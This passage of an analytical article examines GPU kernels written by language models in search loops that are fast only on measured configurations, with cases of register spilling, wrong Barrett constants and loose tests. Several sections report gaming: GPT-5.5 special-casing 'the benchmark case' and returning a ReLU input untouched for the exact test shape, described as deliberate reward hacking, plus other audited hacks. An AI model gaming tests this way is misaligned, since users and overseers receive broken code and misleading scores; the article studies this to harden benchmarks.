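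The split comes with a single edit, so the early rounds of a search can produce useful general improvements even if the final kernel is narrow. But Gallego picked these three searches as examples of divergence, so they show how it can happen but not how often or in which round.

*Metal-Sci* allowed 25 rounds for a fluid simulation and 15 for a wave equation, because trial runs on these tasks were still improving after ten. Opus 4.7's fluid kernel stayed at 1.36 times the seed's speed from round 3 to round 22, then reached 1.46 in round 23. Its wave kernel reached 1.26 in round 14. On the held-out grids, neither finished kernel was faster than the seed. The fluid kernel ran at 0.97 times the seed's speed and the wave kernel at 1.00. The wave kernel had little room to improve there because the seed already reached 97% of the roofline, so of the two, only the fluid kernel could be an example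 of late rounds producing narrow code.

### Narrowness within the measured set

Measuring more configurations makes it harder for a kernel to score well by fitting just one of them, and how much harder depends on how the score combines the results. *Metal-Sci* says that the geometric mean discourages overfitting to one regime, which is true for large losses. If a kernel becomes ten times slower on one of three configurations, its score falls by a factor of 2.2, and it would have to run faster on the other two to make up for that.

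Small losses are much easier to offset. A kernel's score rises whenever its three speedup factors multiply to more than 1, so doubling the speed on one configuration offsets a loss of up to 29% on each of the other two. The geometric mean also counts a relative gain equally wherever it occurs. Suppose a kernel reaches 10%, 40% and 80% of the roofline on its three configurations, and an edit raises the 10% to 20%. The geometric mean rises by 26%, whereas the arithmetic mean would rise by only 8%. A search that uses the geometric mean will therefore favour whichever configuration has the easiest relative gains.

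Opus 4.7's kernel for the Ising model is a case of this. The Ising model represents a magnet as a grid, or lattice, of sites that each point up or down, and the kernel repeatedly decides which sites to flip. The search measured square lattices with sides of 256, 1,024 and 2,048. The final kernel had a measured speedup of 1.13, but on both larger lattices it ran at 0.96 times the seed's speed, and Gallego says that the loop promoted it on its small-lattice gain alone. For the three results to average 1.13, the speedup on the smallest lattice must have been about 1.6:

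$$\sqrt[3]{1.57\times0.96\times0.96}\approx1.13$$

The smallest lattice has about 1% of the sites in the three lattices combined. If run time is proportional to the number of sites, updating each lattice once would take about 4% longer with the higher-scoring kernel than with the seed. The held-out lattice, with a side of 1,536, is between the two sizes on which the kernel was slower, and the kernel ran at 0.94 times the seed's speed there. The held-out test therefore confirmed a weakness that was already visible in the individual timings but not in the combined score.

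Losses of 4% to 6% could also be noise, and a second grader that reviewed the case without knowing the first verdict interpreted them that way. Gallego disagrees because the kernel was slower at every large size. Even if the losses are noise, the kernel gained nothing on the two larger lattices, and the loop still recorded a 13% improvement.

A stricter rule could require each new kernel to be at least as fast as the seed on every measured configuration. It would have rejected the Ising kernel. But with margins this small, noise would sometimes make the rule reject good kernels too, so it would need a tolerance or more careful timing.

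### Selection or habit

Narrow code may also come from a language model's training. The model may have learned to write kernels with settings that suit the sizes common in its training data, and it may use those settings whatever the test measures. Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Prior Knowledge or Search?* by asking for kernels without running a search, so no kernels were selected for speed.

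The experiment used two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Coder-Next, and three operations: a matrix multiplication, a convolution fused with several later steps, and a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities. Each operation had ten input sizes, from small to large, and the models generated 20 kernels per size, at three levels of randomness. Every prompt included reference code containing the input dimensions. Half of the prompts also repeated the dimensions at the end, with an instruction to treat them as the main target for optimisation.

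The models wrote much the same kernels at every size, and the extra instruction had no measurable effect. For the fused convolution, about 80% of the kernels used 256 threads per block. For matrix multiplication, Redko and colleagues report that three distinct values covered up to 78% of the kernels, but this probably overstates the uniformity. Their detailed results list a tile size of 32 for each of the three dimensions, and each setting appears in only about 27% of the kernels. The 78% looks like the sum of these three shares, which may largely count the same kernels. The evidence that the models reuse fixed settings is strongest for the convolution and more moderate for the other two operations.

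To measure how much the usual settings slow a kernel, the researchers kept the algorithm fixed and searched for the best settings at several sizes. For a softmax on a 1,024 × 16,384 array, the best choice was 1,024 threads, and the usual 256 took 1.76 times as long. For a 4096 × 4096 × 4096 matrix multiplication, the usual tiles took 1.67 times as long as the best ones. The usual settings were at most 3% slower than the best ones on the smallest inputs, and for the convolution this held at every size tested.

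If a model writes the same kernel for every size out of habit, that kernel should be no more likely to suit the sizes a search measures than the held-out size. Selection keeps the candidates that do well on the measured sizes, so it should open a gap between measured and held-out speed. The gaps in Gallego's results fit selection better than habit, and so do some of the models' own explanations. Opus 4.7, for example, described one of its edits as a fast path for "the benchmark case".

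The effect of selection can still be hard to tell apart from the model's own habits. Many of the sizes that Gallego measured were powers of two, which are also common in published code. A model that habitually writes for powers of two would do well on those sizes and worse on a held-out size such as 192 or 1,536, even without any selection. A direct test would be to repeat the search, measuring the configurations that were previously held out and holding out one that was previously measured. If selection is the cause, the fast path should now cover the newly measured configurations.

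A model's habitual choices can also persist inside a tuning loop and limit the options available for selection. In another experiment, Redko and colleagues fixed the kernel code and gave gpt-oss-120b 50 trials to find the best thread counts and tile sizes for each of 18 workloads. A conventional optimiser, Optuna-TPE, searched the same options with as many trials. On the softmax workloads, 84% of the model's thread counts fell in the lowest part of the range, compared with 14% of the optimiser's. The optimiser found the faster setting on 14 of the 18 workloads. The model explored only a small part of the options even though it had timings for the exact shape it was tuning. Such a search can produce a kernel that is poorly tuned even for the shape it measures.

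The same group also reduced the input sizes of KernelBench tasks, in one case from a 2,048 × 8,192 × 4,096 matrix multiplication to 128 × 512 × 256. They compared a language-model loop with MetaSchedule, an automatic tuner that learns from its own timings, with both working in the TVM compiler's intermediate language. The two were roughly level at the original sizes, but at the small sizes MetaSchedule did better on 65% to 71% of the kernels, depending on the model. The loop timed its kernels at those small sizes, so overfitting to some other measured size cannot explain the result. The researchers suggest, as a hypothesis, that the models relied on settings suited to more common shapes. The models were also working in a language that is rare in public code, but this was equally true at the original sizes.

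Telling a model the input shape may help more when a search loop tests the kernels it writes. In an evolutionary search that optimised speed on a single configuration, Lange and colleagues found that putting the shape in the prompt could make kernels faster. Redko and colleagues found that an instruction emphasising the shape had no effect, but all their prompts already contained the shape, and they had no loop to keep good shape-specific ideas and discard bad ones. Either difference could explain the apparently conflicting results, and the models and tasks also differed.

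### Would another search find the same thing?

Each pairing of task and model had only one search, so any single narrow kernel could be due to chance. As a partial check, Gallego repeated three of Opus 4.7's cryptography searches once each, with the same set-up but new samples from the model.

The repeated search on hash chains again produced a kernel that transferred well, with a speedup of 17.6 on both the measured and the held-out configurations. On sumcheck, a step in many zero-knowledge proofs, the original kernel was 8.1 times as fast as the seed during the search but 0.89 times as fast on the held-out configuration. The repeat produced different code, with speedups of 5.3 and again 0.89. The original kernel had a special path for one value of a parameter. The new one had no such branch and got its speed by improving the arithmetic for only one of the two number systems it had to support.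 In the third search, on multiplication in a binary number system, none of the ten new candidates beat the seed, so there was no speedup to test on a held-out configuration.

In the sumcheck task, two searches found different ways to be fast only on the measured input shapes. This is what one would expect if selection pressure matters more than any particular trick, though the evidence is limited to one task and one repeat. The binary multiplication result suggests that chance also plays a large part, because whether a search produces a win at all can change from one run to the next.

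Chips other than the M1 Pro have different amounts of register space, cache and memory bandwidth, so whether a kernel transfers could depend on the chip. Newer models have replaced all three that Gallego tested. Better models might write better fallbacks without being asked, or they might get better at finding the configurations that a test measures. The scoring rule would reward only the second improvement.

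Lange and colleagues provide some evidence from other hardware and older models. Their search used NVIDIA H100 GPUs and candidates from o3, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1. They compared the finished kernels with PyTorch on shapes the search had not used. The kernels for two simple operations, a layer normalisation and a small linear layer, lost speed on the new shapes, but the kernel for a block of ResNet, an image-recognition network, kept its advantage.

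## Kernels that stay correct but lose their speed on other configurations

Most of the winning kernels that did not transfer in Gallego's experiments still gave correct results on the held-out configuration. Two of these lost their speed advantage because of hardware limits, and the rest because of how the model had written them. In some of the rest, the cause is a branch that anyone reading the code would notice, but the code in others looks completely general.

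### A branch for the measured case

The sumcheck task takes d tables of numbers and does all its arithmetic modulo a prime. The kernel pairs up the entries of each table and treats each pair as two points on a straight line, at t = 0 and t = 1. It multiplies the d lines together and adds up the products over all pairs. If the two entries of pair j in table i are a and b, the required totals are

$$h(t)=\sum_j\prod_{i=1}^{d}\big(a_{ij}+t\,(b_{ij}-a_{ij})\big),\qquad t=0,1,\dots,d$$

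All three measured configurations had d = 2. In the fourth round, Opus 4.7 added a separate path for that value. Simplified, the code looks like this:

```
if (d == 2) {
    // x0, x1: a pair from table 1;  y0, y1: a pair from table 2
    h0 = mul(x0, y0);
    h1 = mul(x1, y1);
    h2 = mul(2*x1 - x0, 2*y1 - y0);
} else {
    // loop over all d tables and all d+1 values of t
}
```

The first path needs three multiplications and no loop. The second works for any d, but the search never timed it. The finished kernel was 8.14 times as fast as the seed on the measured configurations but 0.90 times as fast on the held-out one, where d was 3.

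The branch may not be the main cause of that loss, because the held-out configuration also used a different prime. The measured configurations used the 64-bit prime Goldilocks, and the held-out one used the 31-bit prime BabyBear. In the repeated search, Opus 4.7 wrote a kernel with no branch on d, and the held-out speed was almost the same. Gallego then varied the degree and the prime separately for that second kernel. It ran at 3.7 to 11 times the seed's speed with Goldilocks, and at 0.85 to 1.17 times with BabyBear. The first kernel may have had the same weakness as well as the branch.

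Gemini 3.1 Pro also optimized only the Goldilocks arithmetic in its sumcheck kernel, although the task requires separate arithmetic for the Goldilocks and BabyBear primes. The kernel's speedup was 7.27 on the measured configurations and 0.93 on the held-out one, which uses BabyBear. GPT-5.5's kernel reached 10.1 and 4.28, so a kernel can be fast on both.

GPT-5.5's fft3d kernel, the example at the start, lost far more speed because its fallback path was so inefficient. The kernel checks the grid's side length N and uses special code for certain values, such as 32. For other values, it falls back to a method whose work grows with the square of N. The search measured cubes with sides of 32, 64 and 128, but the held-out cube had a side of 256.

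A fast Fourier transform of 256 numbers takes about 5 × 256 × 8 = 10,240 operations. Computing each output directly from all the inputs takes 256 × 256 complex multiply-adds, or about 524,000 operations, 51 times as many. The kernel took only about four times as long as the seed, probably because much of the extra arithmetic can run while the chip waits for memory. In the roofline model of the M1 Pro, the fast method needs at least 8 milliseconds to move the data for a 256-sided cube but only 0.4 milliseconds for the arithmetic. The direct method needs at least 23 milliseconds for the arithmetic, so the minimum time rises from 8 to 23 milliseconds, a factor of about three.

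GPT-5.5's Ising and fluid kernels also had branches for measured sizes but lost much less speed. Both had special code for grid sides that are powers of two, and the model justified one such path by writing that "the benchmark sizes are already known". The held-out sides, 1,536 and 192, matched none of the special cases, and the two kernels ran at 0.88 and 1.01 times the seed's speed on them.

### Narrow code with no branch

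Opus 4.7's kernel for *carry-less multiplication* has no new branch. This operation works like long multiplication in binary, except that the columns are added without carrying. Apple's GPUs have no instruction for it, so a kernel has to build it from simpler operations.

Opus 4.7 rewrote a subroutine that multiplies two 64-bit numbers. The new version first makes a 16-entry table of the products of one number with every possible 4-bit pattern. It then goes through the other number four bits at a time, looking up the product for each pattern and combining the results. This takes fewer steps than working bit by bit, but each thread needs space for its table.

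On the measured configurations, the kernel multiplies 128-bit numbers and uses the subroutine three times per thread. The held-out configuration has 256-bit numbers, which the task represents as pairs of 128-bit halves. Multiplying two pairs takes five 128-bit products, so the kernel uses the subroutine 15 times per thread. The compiler *inlines* the subroutine, copying its code into each place where the kernel calls it.

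The kernel was 2.10 times as fast as the seed on the measured configurations but only 0.34 times as fast on the held-out one. Gallego attributes the loss of speed to register spilling. A table of sixteen 64-bit entries fills at least 32 registers of 32 bits, so three tables would fill at least 96, and 15 would fill at least 480, if the compiler kept them all in registers at once. The compiler doesn't have to do that, but the demand for registers clearly rises with the number of tables. The timings are consistent with spilling but don't measure it directly.

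The 256-bit mode does not appear anywhere in Opus 4.7's ten rounds of reasoning. A reader checking the code for suspicious conditions would find none, because the subroutine gives correct products in both modes and the problem appears only after compilation.

Opus 4.7's kernel was slower than two other models' kernels for the same task on both the measured and the held-out configurations, so it did not gain measured speed by giving up generality. Gemini 3.1 Pro's kernel had speedups of 3.44 on the measured configurations and 4.13 on the held-out ones, and GPT-5.5's had 4.25 and 4.49. Gemini's kernel splits each multiplication into smaller ones and needs few registers at the innermost level, so the extra copies did not slow it down. The loop kept Opus 4.7's kernel because it beat the previous best kernel in its own search.

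### A strategy fitted to the data

A kernel can also lose its speed when only the data changes, not the dimensions or parameters. The bucket-scatter task is part of a method for adding up many points on an elliptic curve, each multiplied by a large number called a scalar. The kernel takes 16-bit pieces from each scalar and, for each piece, adds the scalar's point to the bucket with that number. Each piece has 65,536 possible values, so each position in the scalar has 65,536 buckets.

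Two threads must not update the same bucket at the same time, and the hardware cannot update a whole curve point atomically. A kernel's speed therefore depends largely on how it handles these collisions. The measured configurations used uniformly distributed scalars, which spread the points evenly across the buckets. With 16,384 points, each group of four buckets receives one point on average, so collisions are rare.

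The held-out configuration had 16,384 points, the same as one of the measured configurations, but drew its scalars from a heavily skewed Zipf distribution. For each position, about 38% of the points, or roughly 6,200, went to a single bucket.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's kernel assigns each bucket to one thread, which adds that bucket's points one after another. This is efficient when a bucket has one or two points, but with the skewed data one thread has to add thousands of points while others wait. Opus 4.7's kernel collects a bucket's points in a list in shared memory. The list holds at most 1,024 points, and the kernel switches to a slow path when it overflows. According to a comment in the code, the expected number of matches is about two per chunk of data. On the skewed data, Gemini's speedup fell from 6.87x to 1.02x, and Opus's from 8.36x to 1.18x.

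The final kernels probably stayed about as fast as the seed because the seed also uses one thread per bucket, so it too must process the crowded bucket one point at a time. A held-out speedup of 1.02 means that the gain over the seed has nearly vanished. It does not measure how much longer the final kernels and the seed take on skewed data than on uniform data.

A guard for the input distribution is harder to write than one for the input shape. Checking a dimension takes one comparison before the launch, but checking the distribution requires inspecting the data. Opus 4.7's overflow check is in effect such a guard, and it keeps the results correct, but the kernel has no fallback path that handles crowded buckets efficiently.

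### What the lost speed costs a user

How much a narrow kernel costs depends on what a program does with it. Suppose the configurations that the search measured account for a share p of the seed's total run time, and configurations like the held-out one account for the rest. Replacing the seed with the new kernel changes the total run time by the factor

$$\frac{T_{\text{new}}}{T_{\text{seed}}}=\frac{p}{\text{ID}}+\frac{1-p}{\text{HO}}$$

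where ID is the measured speedup and HO the held-out speedup. If HO is below 1, the program breaks even when

$$p=\frac{1/\text{HO}-1}{1/\text{HO}-1/\text{ID}}$$

The table applies this to five kernels, with all speedups relative to the seed.

| Kernel | Measured speedup | Held-out speedup | Run time relative to seed if p = 50% | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fft3d, GPT-5.5 | 2.95 | 0.23 | 2.34 | 84% |
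| Carry-less multiplication, Opus 4.7 | 2.10 | 0.34 | 1.71 | 79% |
| Ising model, GPT-5.5 | 1.09 | 0.88 | 1.03 | 62% |
| Sumcheck, Opus 4.7 | 8.14 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 11% |
| Bucket scatter, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87 | 1.02 | 0.56 | none; always faster |

The sumcheck kernel counts as a failure to transfer, yet most users with a mixed workload would be better off with it than with the seed. Its gain on the measured configurations is large enough to offset a 10% loss of speed elsewhere once those configurations take up 11% of the time. The Ising kernel loses about as much speed on its held-out configuration but gains only 9% on the measured ones, so the measured ones must take up 62% of the time to offset the loss. Almost anyone who uses larger grids would be better off with the seed than with the fft3d kernel.

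The share p is a share of run time, which can differ greatly from the share of calls. A cube with a side of 256 has eight times as many points as one with a side of 128. If the seed's run time is proportional to the number of points, a program would have to make about 40 calls at side 128 for every call at side 256 to break even with the fft3d kernel.

These figures are approximate because ID is a geometric mean over three configurations, and someone who uses only one of them may get a speedup well above or below the mean. The calculation also uses the seed as the baseline, so a user who already has a well-tuned library needs to compare the new kernel with that library instead.

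A user who knows about the slowdown can avoid most of it by using the new kernel only on the measured configurations and keeping the seed for everything else. The total run time is then p/ID + (1 − p) times the seed's. With p at 50%, that is 0.67 instead of 2.34 for fft3d, and 0.74 instead of 1.71 for carry-less multiplication. But a user who sees only the measured speedup has no reason to keep the seed.

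### Unseen shapes on NVIDIA's chips

In their search, Lange and colleagues checked each kernel's correctness on several configurations but timed it on only one. Two kernels then lost speed on unseen shapes. One was the Linear-ReLU kernel, which computes a small layer of a digit-recognition network and sets negative results to zero.

The Linear-ReLU kernel's code suggests one reason for its loss. For each output, a group of 32 threads reads a full row of inputs and a full row of weights and computes their dot product. The kernel doesn't use shared memory to reuse loaded numbers across outputs, so it does only half a multiply-add per number loaded, compared with 16 for the 32 × 32 tiles described earlier.

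This hardly matters for a tiny layer. For the backward pass of a similar layer, the search timed a configuration with 128 inputs and 10 outputs, whose weights take up only 5 KB. The GPU can keep these weights in its cache, so rereading them takes little time. The correctness tests for the same task go up to 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, where the weights take up 64 MB. A kernel that rereads them for every row of inputs would probably be much slower there than one that uses tiles.

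The PyTorch baseline may also have contributed to the lost speedups. PyTorch's libraries choose a kernel by shape, so a generated kernel's speedup can fall because the library performs better at the new shape, even if the generated kernel is no less efficient there. The ResNet kernel combines several steps that follow a convolution, which avoids some reads and writes to global memory at every size. That could explain why its advantage lasted, but Lange and colleagues did not test any explanation.

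Another of their kernels shows how to limit the slowdown when an input matches no special case. It computes cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, with separate paths for 10 and 100 classes and a general path for other numbers. All three use the same algorithm. The main difference is that the compiler can fully unroll the loops in the special paths, so an input with 50 classes should lose only that benefit. GPT-5.5's fft3d kernel, by contrast, switches to a much slower algorithm when no special case matches.

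### Gains that held up

A kernel can remain much faster than the seed after a big change of configuration. In the cryptographic lookup check, GPT-5.5's kernel was 46.0 times as fast as the seed with the Goldilocks prime and 27.2 times as fast with BabyBear, which the search never measured. Opus 4.7's kernel lost far more of its speedup with BabyBear but was still 4.8 times as fast as the seed.

Even the drop from 46.0 to 27.2 may have little to do with narrow code. The task needs many divisions modulo a prime. The straightforward method raises a number to a very large power for each division, which takes at least one multiplication per bit of the prime. The task's designer expected models to find a better method, which combines many divisions into one and needs about three multiplications per number. If GPT-5.5's kernel uses this better method, as such a large speedup suggests, it saves less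 with BabyBear because the straightforward method needs only about half as much computation with a 31-bit prime.

Opus 4.7's kernel for multiplying and adding elliptic-curve points kept its full speedup on the held-out configuration, at 2.71 compared with 2.70 on the measured one. The held-out configuration used a different curve and therefore a different prime. The kernel reads the prime and a related constant at run time and passes them to every arithmetic operation. It has no special code for the measured curve, so the new curve goes through the same optimised path.

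Gallego's results do not show that kernels had to be narrow to reach high measured speeds. In seven of the cryptography tasks, at least one model's win transferred and another's did not. The kernel with the highest measured speedup transferred in five of these tasks, although two of those five barely kept a gain. In the other two tasks, the narrow kernel led the best transferring one by only about 4% (1.41 against 1.35, and 1.34 against 1.29). These comparisons are between different models with one search each, so they cannot show how much speed any particular kernel would have lost by being more general. But they do suggest that a loop that rejected narrow kernels would have lost little measured speed on these tasks.

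Chen and colleagues report that ForgeStencil also kept nearly all of its average speedup on shapes it had not been tuned for. The geometric mean speedup across operators was 4.11 on cubes and 4.04 on long slabs and other thin grids. The weakest result was for a stencil that reads all 27 points of a 3×3×3 neighborhood, where the speedup fell from 3.42 on cubes to 2.70 on thin grids.

ForgeStencil's acceptance rule may explain much of this. After every change, the system times the affected case and then all the cases it has already accepted, and it reverts the change if any of them becomes more than 2% slower. A large gain on one shape therefore cannot offset a loss on another, whereas it can under Gallego's geometric mean. The rule protects only shapes on the list, but including both cubes and slabs makes it less likely that a kernel will be fast on one and slow on the other.

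The thin grids were also more familiar to the system than "untuned" suggests. ForgeStencil already has separate kernels for cubes and slabs in some stencils, and its log records a rejected change that made one slab 1.4% slower. The authors ran the test themselves and do not name the baseline for the two averages, 4.11 and 4.04. Both are about twice the 2.08 that they report against public systems across 37 cases, so they must come from a different baseline or a different set of cases. If both averages use the same baseline, their similarity is still informative, but an independent test on shapes that the system had never timed would be much stronger evidence.

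The same group's hardware tests suggest a more general explanation, that a gain lasts as long as the same resource limits the kernel. Kernels tuned on an A100 ran 1.81 times as fast when moved unchanged to the newer H100, about in line with the increase in memory bandwidth, which limited most of them on both chips. On the still newer B200, bandwidth rose by a factor of 2.39 but the kernels sped up by a factor of only 1.51, because delays in fetching data had become the limit.

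A change of configuration can have the same effect on a single chip. Longer numbers made registers the likely limit for Opus 4.7's carry-less multiplication, and skewed data made one crowded bucket the limit in the scatter task. But a stencil usually spends most of its time moving data on a thin grid, just as it does on a cube, so a kernel that moves data efficiently is more likely to stay fast.

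## Kernels that give wrong results on inputs the test never ran

If each thread block of a kernel handles 256 elements of a row, a row of 1,024 elements fills four blocks exactly. A row of 1,000 also needs four, but the last block has 24 positions past the end of the row, which the kernel must skip. Triton's introductory tutorial computes a *tail mask* for this with the line `mask = offsets < n_elements`, which compares each position with the length of the array. Loads and stores then skip every position where the comparison is false.

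A kernel without the mask gives correct results on rows of 1,024 numbers because there is nothing to skip. On rows of 1,000, its last block reads 24 numbers that don't belong to the row. If the rows are stored one after another, these are the first 24 numbers of the next row, and writing results for them can overwrite that row's results. After the last row, the kernel reads and writes outside the array, which may crash the program or silently corrupt other data.

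The kernel also has to fill the masked positions with a value that doesn't change the result. For a sum, that value is 0. For a softmax, which divides the exponential of each number by the sum of all the exponentials, it is minus infinity, whose exponential is 0. Filling with 0 instead adds 1 to the sum, because e⁰ is 1. For a row of 1, 2 and 3 in a block of four, the correct sum is about 30.2. A 0 in the fourth position raises it to about 31.2, so the three probabilities add up to about 0.97 instead of 1.

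### What a fixed shape hides

In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) used this softmax fault and several others to measure what a test at one shape misses. Of the 24 kernels in the experiment, 15 were correct and nine contained a bug Sarkar had planted, modelled on mistakes language models are known to make. Most of the kernels were written in Triton, and a few were stand-ins that ran on a CPU.

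A program generated the test inputs from a description of each kernel's dimensions. It picked each dimension from a list of regular and awkward values, such as row lengths of 1, 3, 7, 256 and 1,025. Each kernel ran on 30 such inputs in 32-bit numbers and 30 in 16-bit numbers, and the program compared the results with a 64-bit reference.

All nine faulty kernels passed the fixed-shape check and failed the varied one. The 15 correct kernels passed both. Sarkar then added a correct and a faulty version of the same attention kernel and repeated the test on five GPU models, with the same results.

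One of the softmax kernels failed on 13 of 30 randomly chosen inputs and on 6 of 10 inputs with irregular dimensions. It never failed on 10 inputs with regular dimensions, because a row of 256 elements leaves no tail of leftover elements. Adding more shapes to a test therefore helps little if all their dimensions are powers of two.

Only three of the nine planted faults depend on the shape. Two are softmax kernels with a tail fault. The third is a matrix multiplication that overwrites its running sum at each step instead of adding to it, so it is correct only when the loop takes a single step. The other six are wrong at almost every shape, and Sarkar says they passed partly because the tolerance was too loose. One omits the factor of 0.5 from GELU, a common activation function, so it returns twice the correct value, for example 1.68 instead of 0.84 for an input of 1. KernelBench's tolerance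 for that value would be about 0.02, so its test should reject this kernel at any shape. The score of nine out of nine therefore overstates how many faults a test misses just because it uses a fixed shape.

Sarkar's experiment measures how well the test catches incorrect kernels. Planted bugs suit this purpose better than real ones because the experimenter knows for certain which kernels are wrong. But because Sarkar planted the bugs, the experiment also does not measure how often language models make such mistakes.

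### Two wrong kernels from real searches

In Gallego's experiments, two of the winning kernels gave wrong results on the held-out configuration. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one of them for the cryptographic lookup check. It ran 36.5 times as fast as the seed on the measured configurations, which all used the Goldilocks prime. The kernel also had a complete code path for the BabyBear prime, but no configuration in the search ran it.

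The fault was a single constant in that path. The kernel used *Barrett reduction*, a method for finding the remainder of x modulo a prime p without a slow division. The programmer works out m = ⌊2⁶⁴/p⌋ in advance, where the brackets mean rounding down. The kernel then computes

$$q=\left\lfloor \frac{x\,m}{2^{64}}\right\rfloor,\qquad r=x-q\,p$$

Because m is rounded down, the quotient q is never too large, so the remainder r is never negative. The remainder may still be a little too big, in which case the kernel subtracts p once or twice more. If m is too large, q can be one too high, which makes r negative, and the unsigned integers in these kernels can't represent negative numbers.

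The same thing happens with small numbers. Take p = 7 and use 64 in place of 2⁶⁴, so m = 9. For x = 20, the product 20 × 9 / 64 is about 2.8, which gives q = 2 and the correct remainder, 6. With m = 10, the product is about 3.1, which gives q = 3 and a remainder of −1.

For BabyBear, the constant m should be 9,162,596,893, and Gemini's value was 5 too large. Hardly anyone would notice the error by reading the code, but running that path would have exposed it immediately. If the rest of the reduction was standard, about a quarter of products of two random numbers below the prime would be wrong. GPT-5.5 used the correct constant on the same task, and its kernel passed.

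Opus 4.7 wrote the other wrong kernel, for a task Gallego calls hmc. The task is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method for drawing random samples from a probability distribution in many dimensions. The search measured kernels in 8, 16 and 32 dimensions. Opus 4.7 wrote a template that the compiler turned into one version for each size, with the length of every array and loop fixed. That made the kernel 10.6 times as fast as the seed.

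The code sent every other size to the version for 32 dimensions. The held-out configuration had 24 dimensions, so the kernel computed with the wrong dimension and failed. For example, if a 24 × 24 matrix is stored row by row, code that expects rows of 32 reads the first eight entries of the second row as the end of the first. A general fallback path, like the seed's code, would have avoided the failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro's kernel for the same task was about as fast and gave correct results in 24 dimensions.

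Two failures in 53 wins is a low rate, and it depends on which kernels a search happens to produce. In 18 later searches on three of the cryptography tasks, one more final kernel gave wrong results on its held-out configuration. Opus 4.7 wrote it for a transform used in lattice cryptography, though the same model's kernel for that task in the original search was correct.

### A shortcut for the exact test input

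The Barrett and hmc kernels failed when a test used a different prime or dimension, but a ReLU kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for KernelBench would pass a test at any other shape. The ReLU activation function keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. According to *KernelBench-Verified*, the input for Problem 19 of KernelBench's first level is a 4,096 × 393,216 array of random numbers between 0 and 1. None of them is negative, so the correct output is identical to the input.

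The prompt given to GPT-5.5 contained the function that generates these inputs, which shows both their shape and their range of values. The code GPT-5.5 wrote checks whether the input's shape is 4,096 × 393,216. If it is, the code returns the input array without computing anything. Otherwise, it runs a proper ReLU kernel. The benchmark recorded a 374× speedup over PyTorch, the highest in the evaluation.

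| Test input | What the code does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tested shape, no negative values | Returns the input | Correct |
| Another shape, no negative values | Runs the real ReLU kernel | Correct |
| Another shape, some negative values | Runs the real ReLU kernel | Correct |
| Tested shape, some negative values | Returns the input | Wrong |

Only the last test finds the fault. Changing the shape, with or without changing the values, sends the input to the fallback path, which is correct. A program like Sarkar's, which picks dimensions from a list, would miss the fault unless it happened to pick exactly 4,096 × 393,216.

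The authors call this deliberate reward hacking, meaning that the model scored well by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. They believe GPT-5.5 added the fallback to pass checks at other shapes. The shortcut is hard to explain as an accident, since it depends on the exact test shape and is right only for the test's values. The fallback is weaker evidence of intent, because a careful programmer would also write one after a special case.

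The speed alone should have raised suspicion. A real ReLU kernel has to read the 6.4 GB array and write a result of the same size. The H200 GPU in this evaluation can move 4.8 TB a second, so this takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. A real kernel could be 374 times as fast as PyTorch only if PyTorch were using less than 0.3% of the memory bandwidth.

### Four sets of values at one shape

*KernelBench-Verified* catches the ReLU shortcut by changing the input values but not the shape, because it treats shape specialisation as legitimate. It checks each kernel on the original test input and on three copies with the values multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. Whole numbers and zeros stay the same, which preserves patterns such as triangular matrices. A kernel that fails on any of the four inputs counts as incorrect. Timing uses only the original values.

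Negation caught the most failures for every model, mainly shortcuts that relied on positive inputs. The two changes of scale tend to catch numerical mistakes. In Problem 37 of the second level, GPT-5.5 computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This formula is popular because it needs only one pass over the data, but it can lose precision when the two terms are large and nearly equal. If the values average 1,000 and their variance is 0.01, the mean of the squares is 1,000,000.01. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 0.0625 apart, so the variance is lost to rounding.

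That kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs, but it rose to 0.236 with the tripled values and 0.089 with the reduced ones, against a tolerance of 0.001. GPT-5.5 had made an ordinary numerical error that happened not to show up on values between 0 and 1, and nothing suggests that it was exploiting the test.

The study counted a task as affected by the new tests if at least one of seven models wrote a kernel for it that passed with the original values and failed with changed ones.

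| KernelBench level | Problems | Affected only by the changed values | Affected by both the values and the new timing baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, single operations | 100 | 26 | 0 |
| 2, chains of operations | 100 | 2 | 5 |
| 3, whole networks | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 250 | 29 (11.6%) | 6 (2.4%) |

The 11.6% is the share of problems for which at least one of the seven models wrote a faulty kernel, so the share of kernels that are faulty could be much lower. Almost all the affected problems are single operations, where a shortcut is easiest. For example, a kernel can skip a ReLU without changing the result if the inputs are positive, but a whole network usually produces negative numbers at some intermediate step, whatever its inputs.

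### What the changed values still miss

Some questionable kernels passed all four versions. In an audit of 453 fast kernels, the researchers classed four as genuine hacks and replaced them with new kernels that the models wrote without seeing the test inputs.

Kimi K2.6 wrote one of the four kernels, which computes the hinge loss, a measure of classification error. The input is a 32,768 × 32,768 array of predictions and a list of 32,768 labels. The reference matches each label with a column, but the kernel matches each label with a row. The kernel ran 8.3 times as fast as PyTorch.

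The output is a single average over about a billion terms. Because the predictions are random and unrelated to the labels, mixing up rows and columns changes this average by only about 0.00001, and multiplying the inputs by a constant doesn't expose the error. A smaller array would, since the typical error at 32 × 32 would be about 0.013, several times the tolerance. Here changing the shape exposes a fault that changing the values does not, the reverse of the ReLU case, so a thorough test needs to vary both.

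The paper's verdict on another of the four is doubtful. GPT-5.5's kernel for a cumulative product, in which each output is the product of all inputs up to that point, first fills the output with zeros, then multiplies along the row until the product is exactly zero. With inputs between 0 and 1, the product becomes too small to represent as a 32-bit number within about 150 of the 32,768 elements, so the kernel skips nearly all the work. It was 4.3 times as fast as PyTorch.

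The printed code for this kernel stops only after the product reaches zero, and multiplying zero by more finite numbers still gives zero. Its results are therefore wrong only if an infinity or a "not a number" value comes later in the row. *KernelBench-Verified* argues that a long run of inputs above 1 would break the kernel, but on ordinary inputs of that kind it would give correct results and lose its speed advantage. A correctness test can't detect the lost speed, and the evaluation doesn't time kernels on the changed values. The tripled inputs would have been the most interesting case, but the reference itself overflows on them, so *KernelBench-Verified* dropped that version for this problem.

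### The fall from 1.43 to 0.88

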